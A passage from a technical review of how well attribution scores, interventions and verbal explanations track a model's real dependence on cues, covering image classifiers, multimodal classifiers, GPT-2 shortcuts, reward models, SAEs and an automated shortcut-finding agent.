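*Hide and Seek* tests whether concept scores correctly rank the natural concepts in a picture. For each of 26 facial concepts, such as a smile or eyeglasses, the researchers used existing outlines to black out the relevant regions in 100 pictures, then averaged the drop in the classifier's predicted probability. This gave one reference order for the class "male" and another for "attractive". They then calculated each method's rank correlation with these orders.

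For a ResNet-18, the average correlation with the reference was 0.615 for *Hide and Seek* and 0.319 for TCAV. If the scores roughly follow bell curves, *Hide and Seek* puts about 72 percent of pairs of concepts in the same order as the reference and TCAV about 61 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. *Hide and Seek* also did better on two other networks. With only 26 concepts per class, each correlation has a standard error of roughly 0.2, so the consistency across networks is more convincing than any single figure.

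The reference order and the scores of *Hide and Seek* both come from masking, which favours the method. The researchers acknowledge this and offer their experiment with coloured blocks as a separate check. They also chose the method's settings by how well its results agreed with the reference order, which favours it a little more. Even so, masking doesn't guarantee a high correlation. When the researchers replaced SigLIP, the model that finds the concept in the picture, with a similar model, OpenCLIP-H, the correlation fell to between 0.19 and 0.35.

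The results on everyday scenes suggest that the reference order may be unreliable. Over 103 concepts, *Hide and Seek*'s agreement with that order was only 0.26 to 0.34, and TCAV's was 0.03 to 0.12. *Hide and Seek* and the reference both hide a region and record the drop in probability, but they find the region in different ways, fill it differently and use different pictures. *Hide and Seek* also divides its average by the spread across pictures, and the reference does not. If these differences are enough to change most of the order, a gradient-based score's disagreement with the reference can't all be counted as error in the score.

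### Image or text

A simpler ranking question is which input decides the output of a model that takes both an image and a text. Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, trained classifiers for which the answer is known. Each input pairs a picture of a digit with a text that contains an independently chosen number. One classifier learned to report the digit in the picture, and the other learned to report the number in the text. Each is a trained classifier on top of Gemma-3-4B, a small multimodal language model.

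The researchers explained 100 predictions of each classifier and counted how often a method gave the larger share to the correct input. Input×Gradient multiplies each input value by its gradient. MM-SHAP adds up Shapley values over image regions and words. InterSHAP also separates the joint effect of image and text from their individual effects. CMA, the researchers' own method, generates an alternative image and text that together change the prediction, then evaluates all four combinations of original and alternative. With $v$ as the log-odds of the original prediction, the image's contribution is

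$$\Phi_I = v(\text{original image, new text}) - v(\text{new image, new text}),$$

and the text's contribution is the same with the roles exchanged.

| Method | Image's share, image classifier | Image's share, text classifier | Correct, image classifier | Correct, text classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 83.9% | 77.3% | 94.3% | 12.0% |
| Kernel SHAP | 63.1% | 51.6% | 99.7% | 40.0% |
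| MM-SHAP | 45.0% | 35.4% | 28.0% | 97.0% |
| InterSHAP | 91.2% | 2.0% | 100% | 100% |
| CMA | 87.7% | 4.8% | 100% | 100% |

Input×Gradient looks excellent on the image classifier because it nearly always favours the image. It averages 53 percent over the two classifiers, compared with 50 percent for always choosing the image. MM-SHAP has the opposite bias. Testing on only one classifier would have made one of these methods look reliable.

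On average, every method in the table gives the image a larger share for the classifier that uses the image, so even the biased methods rank the two classifiers correctly. But the biased methods often rank the two inputs wrongly within one classifier. For Kernel SHAP, a different threshold for the image share would solve most of this problem. If its shares roughly follow bell curves, the hit rates imply that a prediction of the image classifier has a higher image share than one of the text classifier about 93 percent of the time. For Input×Gradient, the figure is only about 58 percent, so no threshold would help much.

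InterSHAP and CMA both isolate the effect of changing a whole input, which for these classifiers is almost the definition of the correct answer. Their perfect results show that the methods work when one input matters and the other hardly does, but not that they can rank two inputs that both matter when one matters somewhat more.

### A direct test

In a linear model with known coefficients, cues can be ranked by how much the output changes when each feature changes by one unit. The gradient gives these coefficients directly, while Integrated Gradients multiplies each one by the feature's difference from its baseline. A benchmark that ranks by coefficient could therefore mark the gradient correct and Integrated Gradients wrong, even though Integrated Gradients gives the exact effect of moving each feature from its baseline to its actual value.

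A better test would plant several cues, as Alavi does, and reverse the correct answer between two classifiers, as Hasić and colleagues do. UrbanCars is suitable because its pictures consist of separate layers, so an object can be removed without using software to fill in the background behind it. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) already uses these layers to make matched pictures in which only the background changes, only the object disappears, or both happen.

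An experimenter could train some networks on data where the background predicts the label better and others on data where the object does, then keep those in which the edits confirm the intended order. The two cues would differ in size in every picture, so a method that favours large regions would be right for only half of the networks. Networks trained with neither cue linked to the label would supply the reference values to subtract. When making the edits, the experimenter should separately record the change in the class score, the flip rate and which cue wins when the two conflict, because a method may rank the cues correctly by one measure and wrongly by another.

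Each network counts as one independent trial in such a test, however many pictures are used. With ten networks of each kind, random guessing would identify the dominant cue correctly in at least 15 of the 20 about 2 percent of the time.

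## Scores compared with interventions in language models

Text is easier to edit than a photograph. Replacing "a" with "the" leaves no gap to fill and no traces of editing, so experimenters can often measure a model's dependence on a word more cleanly than its dependence on a watermark.

### Attention on two small words

Zhou and colleagues applied their label reassignment to 12,000 beer reviews. They labeled the reviews at random, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in reviews labeled negative, so that only the articles predicted the label. Their classifier was more than 97 percent accurate, so swapping the articles must flip its prediction on at least 94 percent of reviews, by the same formula that gave the minimum flip rate for watermarks.

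The scores tested were attention weights. The classifier turns each word into a vector and takes a weighted sum of the vectors, with weights that add up to 1. Many researchers have treated a word's weight as its importance. Articles made up 7.9 percent of the words and got 8.6 percent of the attention, although they were almost the only useful evidence the classifier had. One likely reason is that the network reads the whole review in both directions before it assigns the weights, so the vector for "beer" in "the beer" can already record that the article was "the". Attention weights show the positions where the network collects information, but that information may have come from other words.

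Users can correct low scores by rescaling them only if the scores are consistently low. In a second dataset, only the articles in the first half of each review predicted the label. Zhou and colleagues trained eleven classifiers on it, and all were more than 97 percent accurate, so all depended heavily on those articles. The articles' share of attention averaged 15.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 25.7 points. These figures are consistent with one classifier having a share above 90 percent and the other ten having shares near 8 percent. Rescaling cannot make scores track dependence when they vary this much among classifiers that all rely heavily on the same cue.

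Zhou and colleagues also tested rationale models, which select some of the words and then classify the review from those words alone. When all the articles were informative, most of these models selected them almost perfectly. When only half were, the models often selected uninformative articles and missed informative ones, especially if they were trained to select words by reinforcement learning. Even an accurate selection would not show how strongly a model depends on a word, because the model either selects the word or leaves it out.

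### Planted words and actors' names

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) proposes a general protocol for testing whether attribution methods find planted word shortcuts. It compares many configurations of the four most popular methods for text classifiers, and reports that some configurations that others had dismissed found shortcuts better than supposedly superior ones. The protocol tests detection, and Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) argue in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* that the test is easy because the planted words are extreme cases.

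Eshuijs and colleagues used actors' names in movie reviews as milder shortcuts. They put one actor's name into a few positive training reviews and another's into a few negative ones, then trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to classify the reviews. When they planted names in 0.3 percent of the training reviews, the name from the negative reviews reduced accuracy on positive test reviews from 84 to 54 percent, and the name from the positive reviews reduced accuracy on negative ones from 70 to 33 percent. At 1 percent, the model misclassified every review with a misleading name.

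They then looked for the parts of the network responsible. GPT-2 gives its answer at the last position in the text, and components called attention heads carry information there from earlier words. A few heads in the late layers responded to the planted names and pushed the answer towards one label. The researchers turned this into a score for each word $i$, head-based token attribution:

$$\mathrm{HTA}(i) = \sum_{h} A_{h,i}\cdot \mathrm{LD}(x_i W_h).$$

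Here $A_{h,i}$ is head $h$'s attention weight from the last position to word $i$, $x_i$ is the word's vector just before that layer, and $W_h$ is the matrix that turns this vector into the head's output. LD is the resulting difference between the raw scores for the two labels. The sum covers only heads whose output clearly favours one label. Unlike the attention weight alone, the score also depends on what the head outputs.

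Eshuijs and colleagues evaluated the score by checking how well it separated the planted name from a random name of the same length and gender. HTA and LIME did better than Integrated Gradients, and HTA separated the two kinds of name more widely relative to the spread of its scores. HTA also needed only one run of the model per review, while LIME needed 3,000. This is again a test of detection. The researchers could also have run a graded test, because they had trained models on several frequencies of planted names and measured each model's loss of accuracy. They could have checked whether the average score on the name rose with that loss.

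Eshuijs and colleagues confirmed by intervention that the heads matter. A misleading actor lowered accuracy by an average of 30 points, but by only 6 when the heads were disabled. Disabling them changed accuracy on the original reviews by less than a point. The scores for individual words are less certain. They warn that when a model processes a sentence as a whole, information about the label may collect at the final period. HTA would then give the period a high score, for much the same reason that attention missed the articles.

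### Finding text cues without attribution scores

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a language model, rather than attribution scores, to look for surface patterns that predict labels. The model reads training examples without their labels and proposes patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text. Software runs these programs over the data and keeps the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of it.

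The steps so far measure only cue strength, so the next step screens the trained classifier. It takes examples where a pattern points to the wrong label and checks whether the classifier predicts that label more often than when the pattern is absent. A higher rate could still come from something that usually accompanies the pattern, so in the last step GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern while preserving the meaning. The program that detects the pattern confirms that it is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. The classifier counts as using the pattern if the probability of the pattern's label falls by more than 0.03 on average and the drop is statistically significant.

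Ravuru and Srivastava tested ten patterns on classifiers that decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. BERT, a language model from 2018, used nine of the patterns, while RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained version, used six. Neither model used a pattern that pairs "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although this pattern multiplied the odds of a contradiction by ten and so would have ranked high by cue strength.

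The requirement to preserve meaning limits what the edits can show. In movie reviews, none of the 13 patterns tested counted as used. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this correct, because the task is about sentiment words. But an edit that removes "wonderful" and keeps the review just as positive presumably adds another word of praise. A classifier could depend heavily on "wonderful" in the original and just as heavily on "superb" in the edit, and the probability would hardly change. The classifier may therefore still use those particular words when they are present, even though the result shows that it doesn't need them.

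Because the method measures a change in probability, its results could be used to check attribution scores on natural text. Each edit removes all the known patterns in an example together, so some of the measurements cover more than one cue. In an audit of 100 edits, 94 kept the correct label.

### Scores on internal parts

Much recent work on language models scores parts of the network, such as attention heads, rather than cues in the input. One head may respond to dozens of cues, and one cue may act through many heads, so even a perfect score for a head doesn't give the model's dependence on any cue. These studies are still useful for evaluating the formulas, many of which are also used to score cues, because researchers can intervene on exactly the part they scored.

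The standard intervention is activation patching. An experimenter runs the model on a base input $b$ and on a source input $s$, for example a review with a planted name and the same review with a neutral name. The experimenter then runs the model on $b$ again, but replaces one component's activation $h(b)$ with the recorded $h(s)$ and lets everything downstream recompute. The change in the output $\ell$ is the component's effect. Every component needs its own run, so researchers often use the gradient to approximate all the effects at once:

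$$\ell(b) - \ell\big(b;\, h \leftarrow h(s)\big) \;\approx\; \big(h(b) - h(s)\big)\cdot \left.\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h}\right|_{b}.$$

This has the same form as the score in a linear model, which is the weight times the distance from the baseline. Here the baseline is the activation on the other input. The formula is exact if the rest of the network is linear.

### Direct contribution and necessity

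Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, compared patching with a simpler score. A reward model reads a prompt and an answer and rates the answer with a number, which developers use to train chatbots. The two reward models in the study have 32 layers, each with an attention block and an MLP block (which processes each position separately). Every block adds its output to a running total, and the reward is a linear function of the final total:

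$$r = w\cdot h_{\text{embed}} + \sum_{j=1}^{64} w\cdot c_j + b_r ,$$

where $h_{\text{embed}}$ is the initial representation of the text, $c_j$ is what block $j$ adds and $b_r$ is a constant. The score of block $j$ is its direct contribution, $w\cdot c_j$. To measure the blocks' effects, Nadaf replaced each block's activations on the better of two answers with its activations on the worse one.

The rankings of the 64 blocks by score and by effect had a mean rank correlation of −0.26 in the reward model Skywork and −0.03 in ArmoRM. For a helpfulness comparison in Skywork, the highest scores were in the last three MLP blocks, while the largest effects were in the first two layers. For each model, these figures come from just one pair of answers for each of three qualities, and the individual correlations range from −0.45 to 0.13.

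Scores and effects can rank blocks in opposite orders even when both are correct. Suppose an early block adds 1 to the reward, and a late block reads this and adds five times as much, for a total of 6. The direct contributions are 1 and 5, but removing the early block also removes the late block's contribution, so the early block's effect is 6. If a backup block supplies whatever the late block fails to supply, removing the late block has no effect, although it still contributes 5 directly. Nadaf explains the results by saying that direct contribution measures what a block adds, while patching measures whether the model depends on it.

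Some of the patching effects may be misleading. Replacing the first MLP block's activations changed the reward by 30.3 in the helpfulness comparison. In Skywork, the rewards for the better and worse answers in such comparisons differ by 6.4 on average. The patch's effect was nearly five times that difference, so it probably put the model into a state that neither answer would produce, much as blacking out part of a brain scan did to the tumor classifier.

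### Small changes and large ones

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, found much better agreement. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features correspond to something recognisable, such as poetry or flattery. Der and colleagues trained SAEs on activations averaged over a whole conversation turn, as well as two kinds that work on individual tokens. They scored the influence of one feature on another in a later layer by multiplying the first feature's activation by a gradient. To test the scores, they shifted the model's activations by one unit in the first feature's direction and recorded the change in the second feature.

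They report "substantial agreement" between scores and effects across 36,000 of these interventions, and the signs almost always matched. Agreement was weaker for turn-averaged features than for token-level ones, and it was also weaker for longer conversations.

This doesn't contradict Nadaf's result, because both the score and the intervention were different. A gradient includes the effect of every route from one feature to the other, including those through later blocks, which a direct contribution leaves out. In the example with the backup block, activation times gradient gives 6 for the early block and 0 for the late one, which are exactly the effects of removing them. The shift of one unit was also probably small compared with the activations, and a gradient is by definition accurate for small changes. Swapping in activations from a different answer is a much larger change, and the error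 of a linear approximation grows roughly with the square of the change.

Der and colleagues tested only the 40 connections with the highest scores in each conversation, so they could not have found strong influences that the scores missed. The scores also include the first feature's activation, while every intervention had the same size. Even in a perfectly linear model, a strongly active feature would therefore have a higher score than its measured effect suggests, so some of the disagreement is not evidence that the gradient is inaccurate.

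One of their case studies does concern input cues. They wrote a system prompt (standing instructions for a chatbot) with twelve paragraphs and asked eight questions, each aimed at one paragraph. The targeted paragraph always received a larger share of the attribution than it did for a neutral question. But with turn-averaged features, its share rose by only 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points, while the same paragraphs' shares for the neutral question ranged from 4 to 20 percent. For the arithmetic question, the share of the paragraph about showing the steps rose from 6.2 to 7.0 percent. That is probably still far below the share of the paragraph with the chatbot's name, which was 20.2 percent for the neutral question. The scores can therefore be used to detect which paragraph has become more relevant if there is a neutral question for comparison, but ranking paragraphs by their scores within one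 response would often give the wrong order. The study did not measure the model's actual dependence on the paragraphs by deleting them.

### When the scores and the effects belong to different models

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, report weak agreement between attribution scores and the effects of interventions on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features in GPT-2. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict a sentence's sentiment from the values of these features at the last token, and used SHAP, Integrated Gradients and similar methods to explain the probes. Then they increased each feature inside GPT-2 and measured how much this changed the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

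Over 116 features, the size of the SHAP score and the size of the effect had a rank correlation of 0.26 for a linear probe and 0.28 for a small neural probe. The signs of the scores did not reliably predict the direction of the effects. The attribution methods agreed with one another much more closely, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 on the neural probe, so agreement between methods is poor evidence that any of them predicts the effects accurately.

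The SHAP scores explain the probe, but the effects come from GPT-2. SHAP is exact for a linear probe, so the correlation of 0.26 largely reflects how similarly the probe and GPT-2 use the features.

The averaged scores failed to predict the direction of the effects for a simpler reason. The score for a feature with weight $w$ is $w(x-\mu)$, and Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged this over 2,000 sentences. The baseline $\mu$ was the average of $x$ over 100 other sentences from the same dataset. These two averages of $x$ differ only by chance, so the sign of the averaged score is nearly random. The probe's weights, which don't have this problem, had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction of the effects. Scores for individual sentences also predicted direction better than the averaged scores did, but the correlations were only 0.14 and 0.09 among the features active in a sentence.

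A further test used 100 pairs of sentences for each of two edits, adding a clause with a clear sentiment or deleting a sentiment word. SHAP identified the changed features with an AUROC of 0.79 for additions but only 0.52 for deletions, close to the 0.50 expected from guessing. Image methods were likewise better at highlighting a watermark than at marking the place where one was missing.

### Learning an order from interventions

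*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) learns the scores from interventions instead of calculating them with a fixed formula. At each training step, the method picks a random number $k$, keeps roughly the $k$ components with the highest scores, and replaces the activations of the rest with those from another input. It then adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. Because the method replaces many components together, it can expose backup components that patching one at a time would miss.

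The method came first on a public benchmark for locating the components behind a behaviour, with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. The benchmark keeps the top-ranked components, replaces the others and measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains, averaged over different numbers of components. The full model scores 1, so a score of 5.6 means the selected components favoured the right answer several times more strongly than the full model does.

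This is possible because some components work against the right answer, and a good order for the benchmark puts them last. If three components contribute 3, 1 and −4, the best order is 3, 1, −4, even though removing the last one changes the output most. The learned order therefore ranks components by how useful they are for producing the answer, which can differ from how much the output depends on them. Arora and colleagues point out that the benchmark's measure has no upper limit, and add a second measure based on how often a small set of components still gives the right answer. On that measure, Integrated Gradients was close to their method and sometimes better.

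In the same comparison, the weaker gradient methods ranked attention heads much as the learned scores did, but they ranked MLP blocks differently. Patching one component at a time gave an MLP ranking closer to that of the learned scores, so replacing patching with its gradient approximation is particularly risky for MLP blocks.

### Explanations in words

A language model can also explain its answer in words. The explanation is more text from the same model, and no formula relates it to the calculation that produced the answer, so only experiments can show whether it names the factors that mattered.

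One existing test changes the input and, when the prediction flips, checks whether the explanation mentions the change. Siegel and Heess (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, object that this test, like the flip rate, misses shifts in probability that leave the predicted label the same. Their measure uses the total shift in the predicted probabilities and checks whether explanations mention a word more often when the shift is larger. Explanations that repeat the whole input get no credit, because they mention every word whether it mattered or not. Siegel and Heess applied the measure to Llama 2 models on three language tasks and found that it captured aspects of faithfulness that the older test missed.

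A single explanation either mentions a concept or doesn't. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) gets a graded score for one question by using the probability that the model's explanations cite each concept as a reason. It calls this probability the explanation-implied effect and compares it with the concept's measured effect on the answer. Suppose that changing a patient's sex in a medical question shifts the answer more than changing the symptoms does, but nine in ten explanations cite the symptoms and none cites the patient's sex. The explanations then rank the two concepts in the wrong order, and the model's faithfulness on that question is low.

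Both measures test more than detection, because a factor with a larger effect should be mentioned more often. But the frequency of mentions has a maximum, as the TCAV score does. If a model cites two factors in every explanation, their frequencies are equal even when one has ten times the effect of the other.

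## Whether people and statistical tests can read dependence from the maps

An attribution share reduces a map of about 50,000 pixel scores to one number. For the ship classifiers, that number barely changed while the networks' dependence on the hull's colour fell by two thirds. The maps may still have changed in other ways, so a person or a statistical test using the whole map might detect the drop in dependence.

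### People judging a dog classifier

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. More than 80 percent of them had some experience with machine learning. They saw four dog images at a time, each with the network's predicted breed and an attribution map, and rated whether the network was ready for sale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

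One network was normal, and another had learned a shortcut because each breed appeared against its own background in training, such as a canyon for beagles and snow for Great Pyrenees. The other conditions were a network trained on random labels, a network with its last layer reset, and a normal network tested on breeds that were not in its training data.

| Rating | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
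|---|---|---|---|
| Normal network, median | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Shortcut network, median | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Normal network, mean | 3.88 | 3.77 | 2.81 |
| Shortcut network, mean | 2.35 | 1.98 | 3.05 |

With gradient and SmoothGrad maps, the mean rating was 1.5 to 1.8 points lower for the shortcut network, but with Integrated Gradients it was slightly higher. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the participants were uncertain about the shortcut network and did not clearly reject it. The ratings varied widely, and some people still recommended the network, although most said that the map did not highlight the part of the picture they expected.

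The participants were much firmer about the network trained on random labels, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, but they judged it mostly by its wrong answers rather than its maps. The shortcut network presumably named most breeds correctly, because its test pictures had the matching backgrounds. If so, the map was the main warning, and some people gave more weight to the correct answers.

These ratings only indirectly measure what people see in a map. A tester might notice that the network uses the background and still consider it good enough to sell. The pictures themselves may also have affected the ratings, since only the shortcut network's dogs stood in front of substituted backgrounds. The study compared only one normal network with one that relied heavily on backgrounds, so it can't show whether people would notice a smaller difference, such as a fall in the flip rate from 39 to 12 percent.

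In another study in their 2022 paper, Adebayo and colleagues told only one of two randomly assigned groups of practitioners about possible shortcuts. They conclude that people can use the maps to identify reliance on a visible shortcut if they know about it beforehand. But the paper also reports false alarms, so people who know to look for a hospital tag may also find it in the map of a network that ignores it.

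People can also learn something about dependence without any explanation. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) asked 240 participants which attributes of synthetic pictures a network used, and compared their answers with the known truth. Participants who saw only pictures with the network's predictions did better than those who saw concept-based explanations, and about as well as those who saw counterfactual explanations, which show how a picture would have to change for the prediction to change. The counterfactuals did make some attributes easier to identify. The study did not test heatmaps, but it suggests that a study of heatmaps should include a group that sees only the pictures and predictions.

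### Training a classifier to read the maps

If people can't read dependence from a map, the information may be missing, or it may be there in a form they don't notice. To find out which, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues replaced the human reader with a classifier in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022). The classifier had to decide from one explanation whether the network behind it depended on a planted artefact. For each artefact, they trained 100 networks that depended on it and 100 that did not. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each kind. The explainer divergence score is the classifier's accuracy, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

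The idea comes from information theory. If both kinds of network are equally common, the lowest average loss that any such classifier can achieve, in bits, is

$$\ell_{\min} = 1 - D_{\mathrm{JS}}(X_0, X_1),$$

where $X_0$ and $X_1$ are the distributions of explanations from the two kinds of network. The Jensen–Shannon divergence $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Real classifiers fell too far short of this optimum for their loss to be a good estimate of it, which is why Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy. High accuracy on unseen networks shows that the explanations contain information about which kind of network produced them. Low accuracy is harder to interpret, because a better classifier might have found more.

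The networks named shapes in two sets of computer-generated pictures, dSprites and 3dshapes. The artefact, which appeared with one class, was a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, or noise over the whole picture. The scores are for Integrated Gradients. "Unrelated pictures" belong to other classes and have no artefact.

| Artefact | dSprites, all | dSprites, unrelated pictures | 3dshapes, all | 3dshapes, unrelated pictures |
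|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

On 3dshapes, the classifier was almost always right, even on pictures that had nothing to do with the artefact. The maps for those pictures show no obvious sign that a person could use. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that explanations often contain substantial information about a network's dependence on an artefact, but in a form people can't perceive.

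That fits the poor results from simple summaries such as Clark and colleagues' watermark ratio, which discards nearly everything else in the map.

The near-perfect scores may not entirely reflect dependence, though. Cardozo and colleagues also constructed ideal heatmaps for two of the dSprites shapes. These highlight the stripe, or the place where it should be, whenever a dependent network would use it, and otherwise highlight the shape. The classifier scored 0.82 on them overall and 0.49 on unrelated pictures, where the ideal maps for both kinds of network are the same. It scored higher on the real 3dshapes maps, so the maps for the two kinds of network must differ there in some way other than highlighting the artefact.

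Cardozo and colleagues suggest that learning a shortcut may change how a network processes every picture. But the classifier could also use any other consistent difference between the two groups of networks, such as higher contrast in one group's maps. The score can't separate dependence on the artefact from mere exposure to it unless the clean networks' training images contained the artefact just as often, spread evenly over the classes.

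The classifier's accuracy also doesn't measure how strongly a network depends on the square. Suppose the square's attribution share averages 0.100 for clean networks and 0.104 for weakly dependent ones, with a standard deviation of 0.001 in each group. A classifier with a cutoff of 0.102 would be right 98 percent of the time. Separating clean networks from strongly dependent ones with a share of 0.300 would raise accuracy by only two points, to almost 100 percent, although the difference in share is fifty times as large.

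The score reveals a weakness in the similarity index from the 2022 paper. In comparisons of a shortcut network's maps with an ideal map, the index gave perfect maps 1.000 and pure noise 0.965. The classifier's accuracy was 0.82 on the perfect maps and 0.51 on the noise.

### Known examples of the shortcut

Cardozo and colleagues' title refers to "unknown" spurious correlations, and a person who reads the map doesn't need to know about the artefact. But the classifier was trained on 140 networks labelled for that artefact. To test whether it can detect unknown shortcuts, they would need to train it on networks with the square, for example, and test it on networks with the stripe. They did not report this test, so their results apply to classifiers trained on examples of the shortcut.

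A reader could learn to judge the degree of dependence only if the training networks covered a range of flip rates and someone measured each rate by editing pictures. An engineer who can do that for a hundred networks can also do it for the network under audit, without needing the map. A trained reader is more useful when an attribute is easy to label but hard to edit. One example is the patient's sex in a brain scan, which networks can often recognise but clinicians can't reliably identify.

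### Ranks instead of scores

OSCAR, which Achara and colleagues published in December 2025, is designed for this kind of attribute. It needs labels for the attribute but no outline of where it appears, and it uses two reference networks instead of 140. One reference network is balanced, and the other predicts the attribute. OSCAR tests whether the audited network's ranking of picture regions differs from the balanced network's in the direction of the attribute-predicting network's.

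The regions can be grid cells, patches that follow the edges in an average picture, or, for the brain scans, the 95 areas of an anatomical atlas. The choice between grids and patches made little difference. Whichever way the images were divided, the correlation in the most skewed datasets was 0.96 or 0.97 for ResNet-50 on faces and between 0.76 and 0.80 for InceptionV3 on chest X-rays.

Using ranks avoids the problem that a map's scale is arbitrary. In Adebayo and colleagues' 2020 paper, SmoothGrad maps from a network that relied on the background had a similarity of 0.63 to an ideal map. Squaring the scores lowered the similarity to 0.06, although squaring doesn't change the order of their absolute values. Achara and colleagues prove that OSCAR's result stays the same under any transformation that preserves the order of the region scores.

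This also means that OSCAR ignores some changes in the size of the scores. Suppose the mouth region scores 0.30, the hair 0.35 and every other region less than 0.05. If the mouth's score falls to 0.10, it still ranks second. The correlation can follow dependence only if regions change rank in enough pictures to move their median ranks. Ranks evidently changed often enough for the correlation to fall as Achara and colleagues added counterexamples to the training data.

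They also show which regions produce the correlation. If $z_{T,r}$ and $z_{S,r}$ are the standardised remainders for region $r$ in the audited network and the attribute network, then

$$\rho = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{r=1}^{n} z_{T,r}\,z_{S,r},$$

so each product is one region's contribution. For faces, the largest contributions came from the lower part of the face when there were few counterexamples, and shifted towards the hair as their number grew. For X-rays they were spread over much of the picture.

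Achara and colleagues test whether a correlation could be due to chance by shuffling the regions 10,000 times and counting how often the result is at least as extreme. ResNet-50's Grad-CAM maps have only 7 by 7 cells before enlargement, so neighbouring regions are quite similar. Shuffling breaks up this similarity, which probably makes the correlations look more significant than they are. The test also checks only whether the correlation is zero. The correlations were stable when the researchers retrained the networks from different starting points, which supports the graded result more directly.

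The evidence is weakest for the brain scans. In the most skewed training set, all the counterexamples came from six people: four healthy men and two women with Alzheimer's disease. The network that predicts sex was right on only 79 percent of the scans, compared with 98 percent of the faces, so its ranking is less reliable evidence of where the attribute appears in the scans.

Achara and colleagues suggest retraining a model until its correlation falls below a threshold. The threshold would have to differ between datasets, because the correlation has no fixed scale. An auditor who has the labels OSCAR requires can also calculate worst-group accuracy, which followed the same trend and is easier to interpret. OSCAR's main advantage over worst-group accuracy is that it shows where in the picture the shortcut may be.

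### An agent that tests its own hypotheses

An auditor with no shortcut in mind has to search for one. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the one behind UrbanCars) automates this search using a language model with tools for generating and editing pictures. The agent, which doesn't use attribution maps, proposes attributes that might matter, such as a beach behind a bird, makes pictures to test them, and revises its list based on the vision model's scores.

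Once the agent reaches a conclusion, a separate copy of the language model writes prompts for ten pictures that should score high and ten that should score low. If the two groups' average scores are too close, the agent looks for what it missed and starts again. It can take up to ten rounds but usually takes two to four.

Li and colleagues tested it on 130 constructed models with 18 types of dependence. Each combines an object detector, with score $O(x)$, and a second model that checks for an attribute. The paper describes the strength parameter $\alpha$ inconsistently: it multiplies the score by $\alpha$ when the attribute is missing, yet says that a higher $\alpha$ means stronger reliance. The reported results fit this version:

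$$f(x) = \begin{cases} O(x) & \text{if the attribute is present,}\\ (1-\alpha)\,O(x) & \text{if it is missing.}\end{cases}$$

Removing the attribute then lowers the score by a fraction $\alpha$, as long as the edit doesn't affect the object detector. Researchers therefore know the dependence in advance and can adjust it, which is rare among benchmarks for finding shortcuts.

The agent answers with a description, such as a preference for surfboards in a beach setting, and does not estimate $\alpha$. Li and colleagues tested two strengths, 0.5 and 0.9, and measured how well the descriptions predicted which new pictures would score high or low. The predictions were better at 0.9. At both strengths, they improved over the rounds and beat those of three simpler methods. At 0.9, a language model that compared the descriptions with the true ones preferred the agent's in 59 to 62 percent of cases,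 where 50 percent would mean no preference.

The agent thus identifies the attribute but doesn't estimate how strongly the model depends on it, although it collects the data to do so. If pictures with the attribute average 0.60 and similar pictures without it average 0.30, the estimate of $\alpha$ is 0.5. Li and colleagues use the gap between the averages only to decide whether the agent should continue. They could have compared such estimates with the true values over the whole range of $\alpha$.

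The agent found that YOLOv8, which detects objects in road scenes, scores pedestrians higher when they are near crosswalks and cyclists higher when they are seen from certain angles. These results suggest that the estimates would depend heavily on which pictures are used.

| Object | Generated pictures, with / without | Implied reduction | Real photographs, with / without | Implied reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
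| Pedestrian | 0.54 / 0.33 | 39% | 0.49 / 0.07 | 86% |
| Cyclist | 0.35 / 0.32 | 9% | 0.18 / 0.03 | 83% |

Each effect has the same direction in generated pictures and in photographs. But in the generated pictures the crosswalk seems to matter about four times as much as the angle, while in the photographs the two matter almost equally. The researchers selected the photographs instead of editing them, so those with and without a crosswalk may also differ in other ways, such as how far away the pedestrian is.

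Ten further models depended on two attributes. When a model needed both for a full score, for example a bench that was wooden and on a beach, the agent found both in four of five cases. When either was enough, it found both in only one of five. Li and colleagues think that the agent stops searching once it has found one attribute. The search is also harder when either attribute is enough, because removing the beach from behind a wooden bench doesn't lower the score. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024. A current model might search more thoroughly, but it would still have to remove both attributes together to see their effect.
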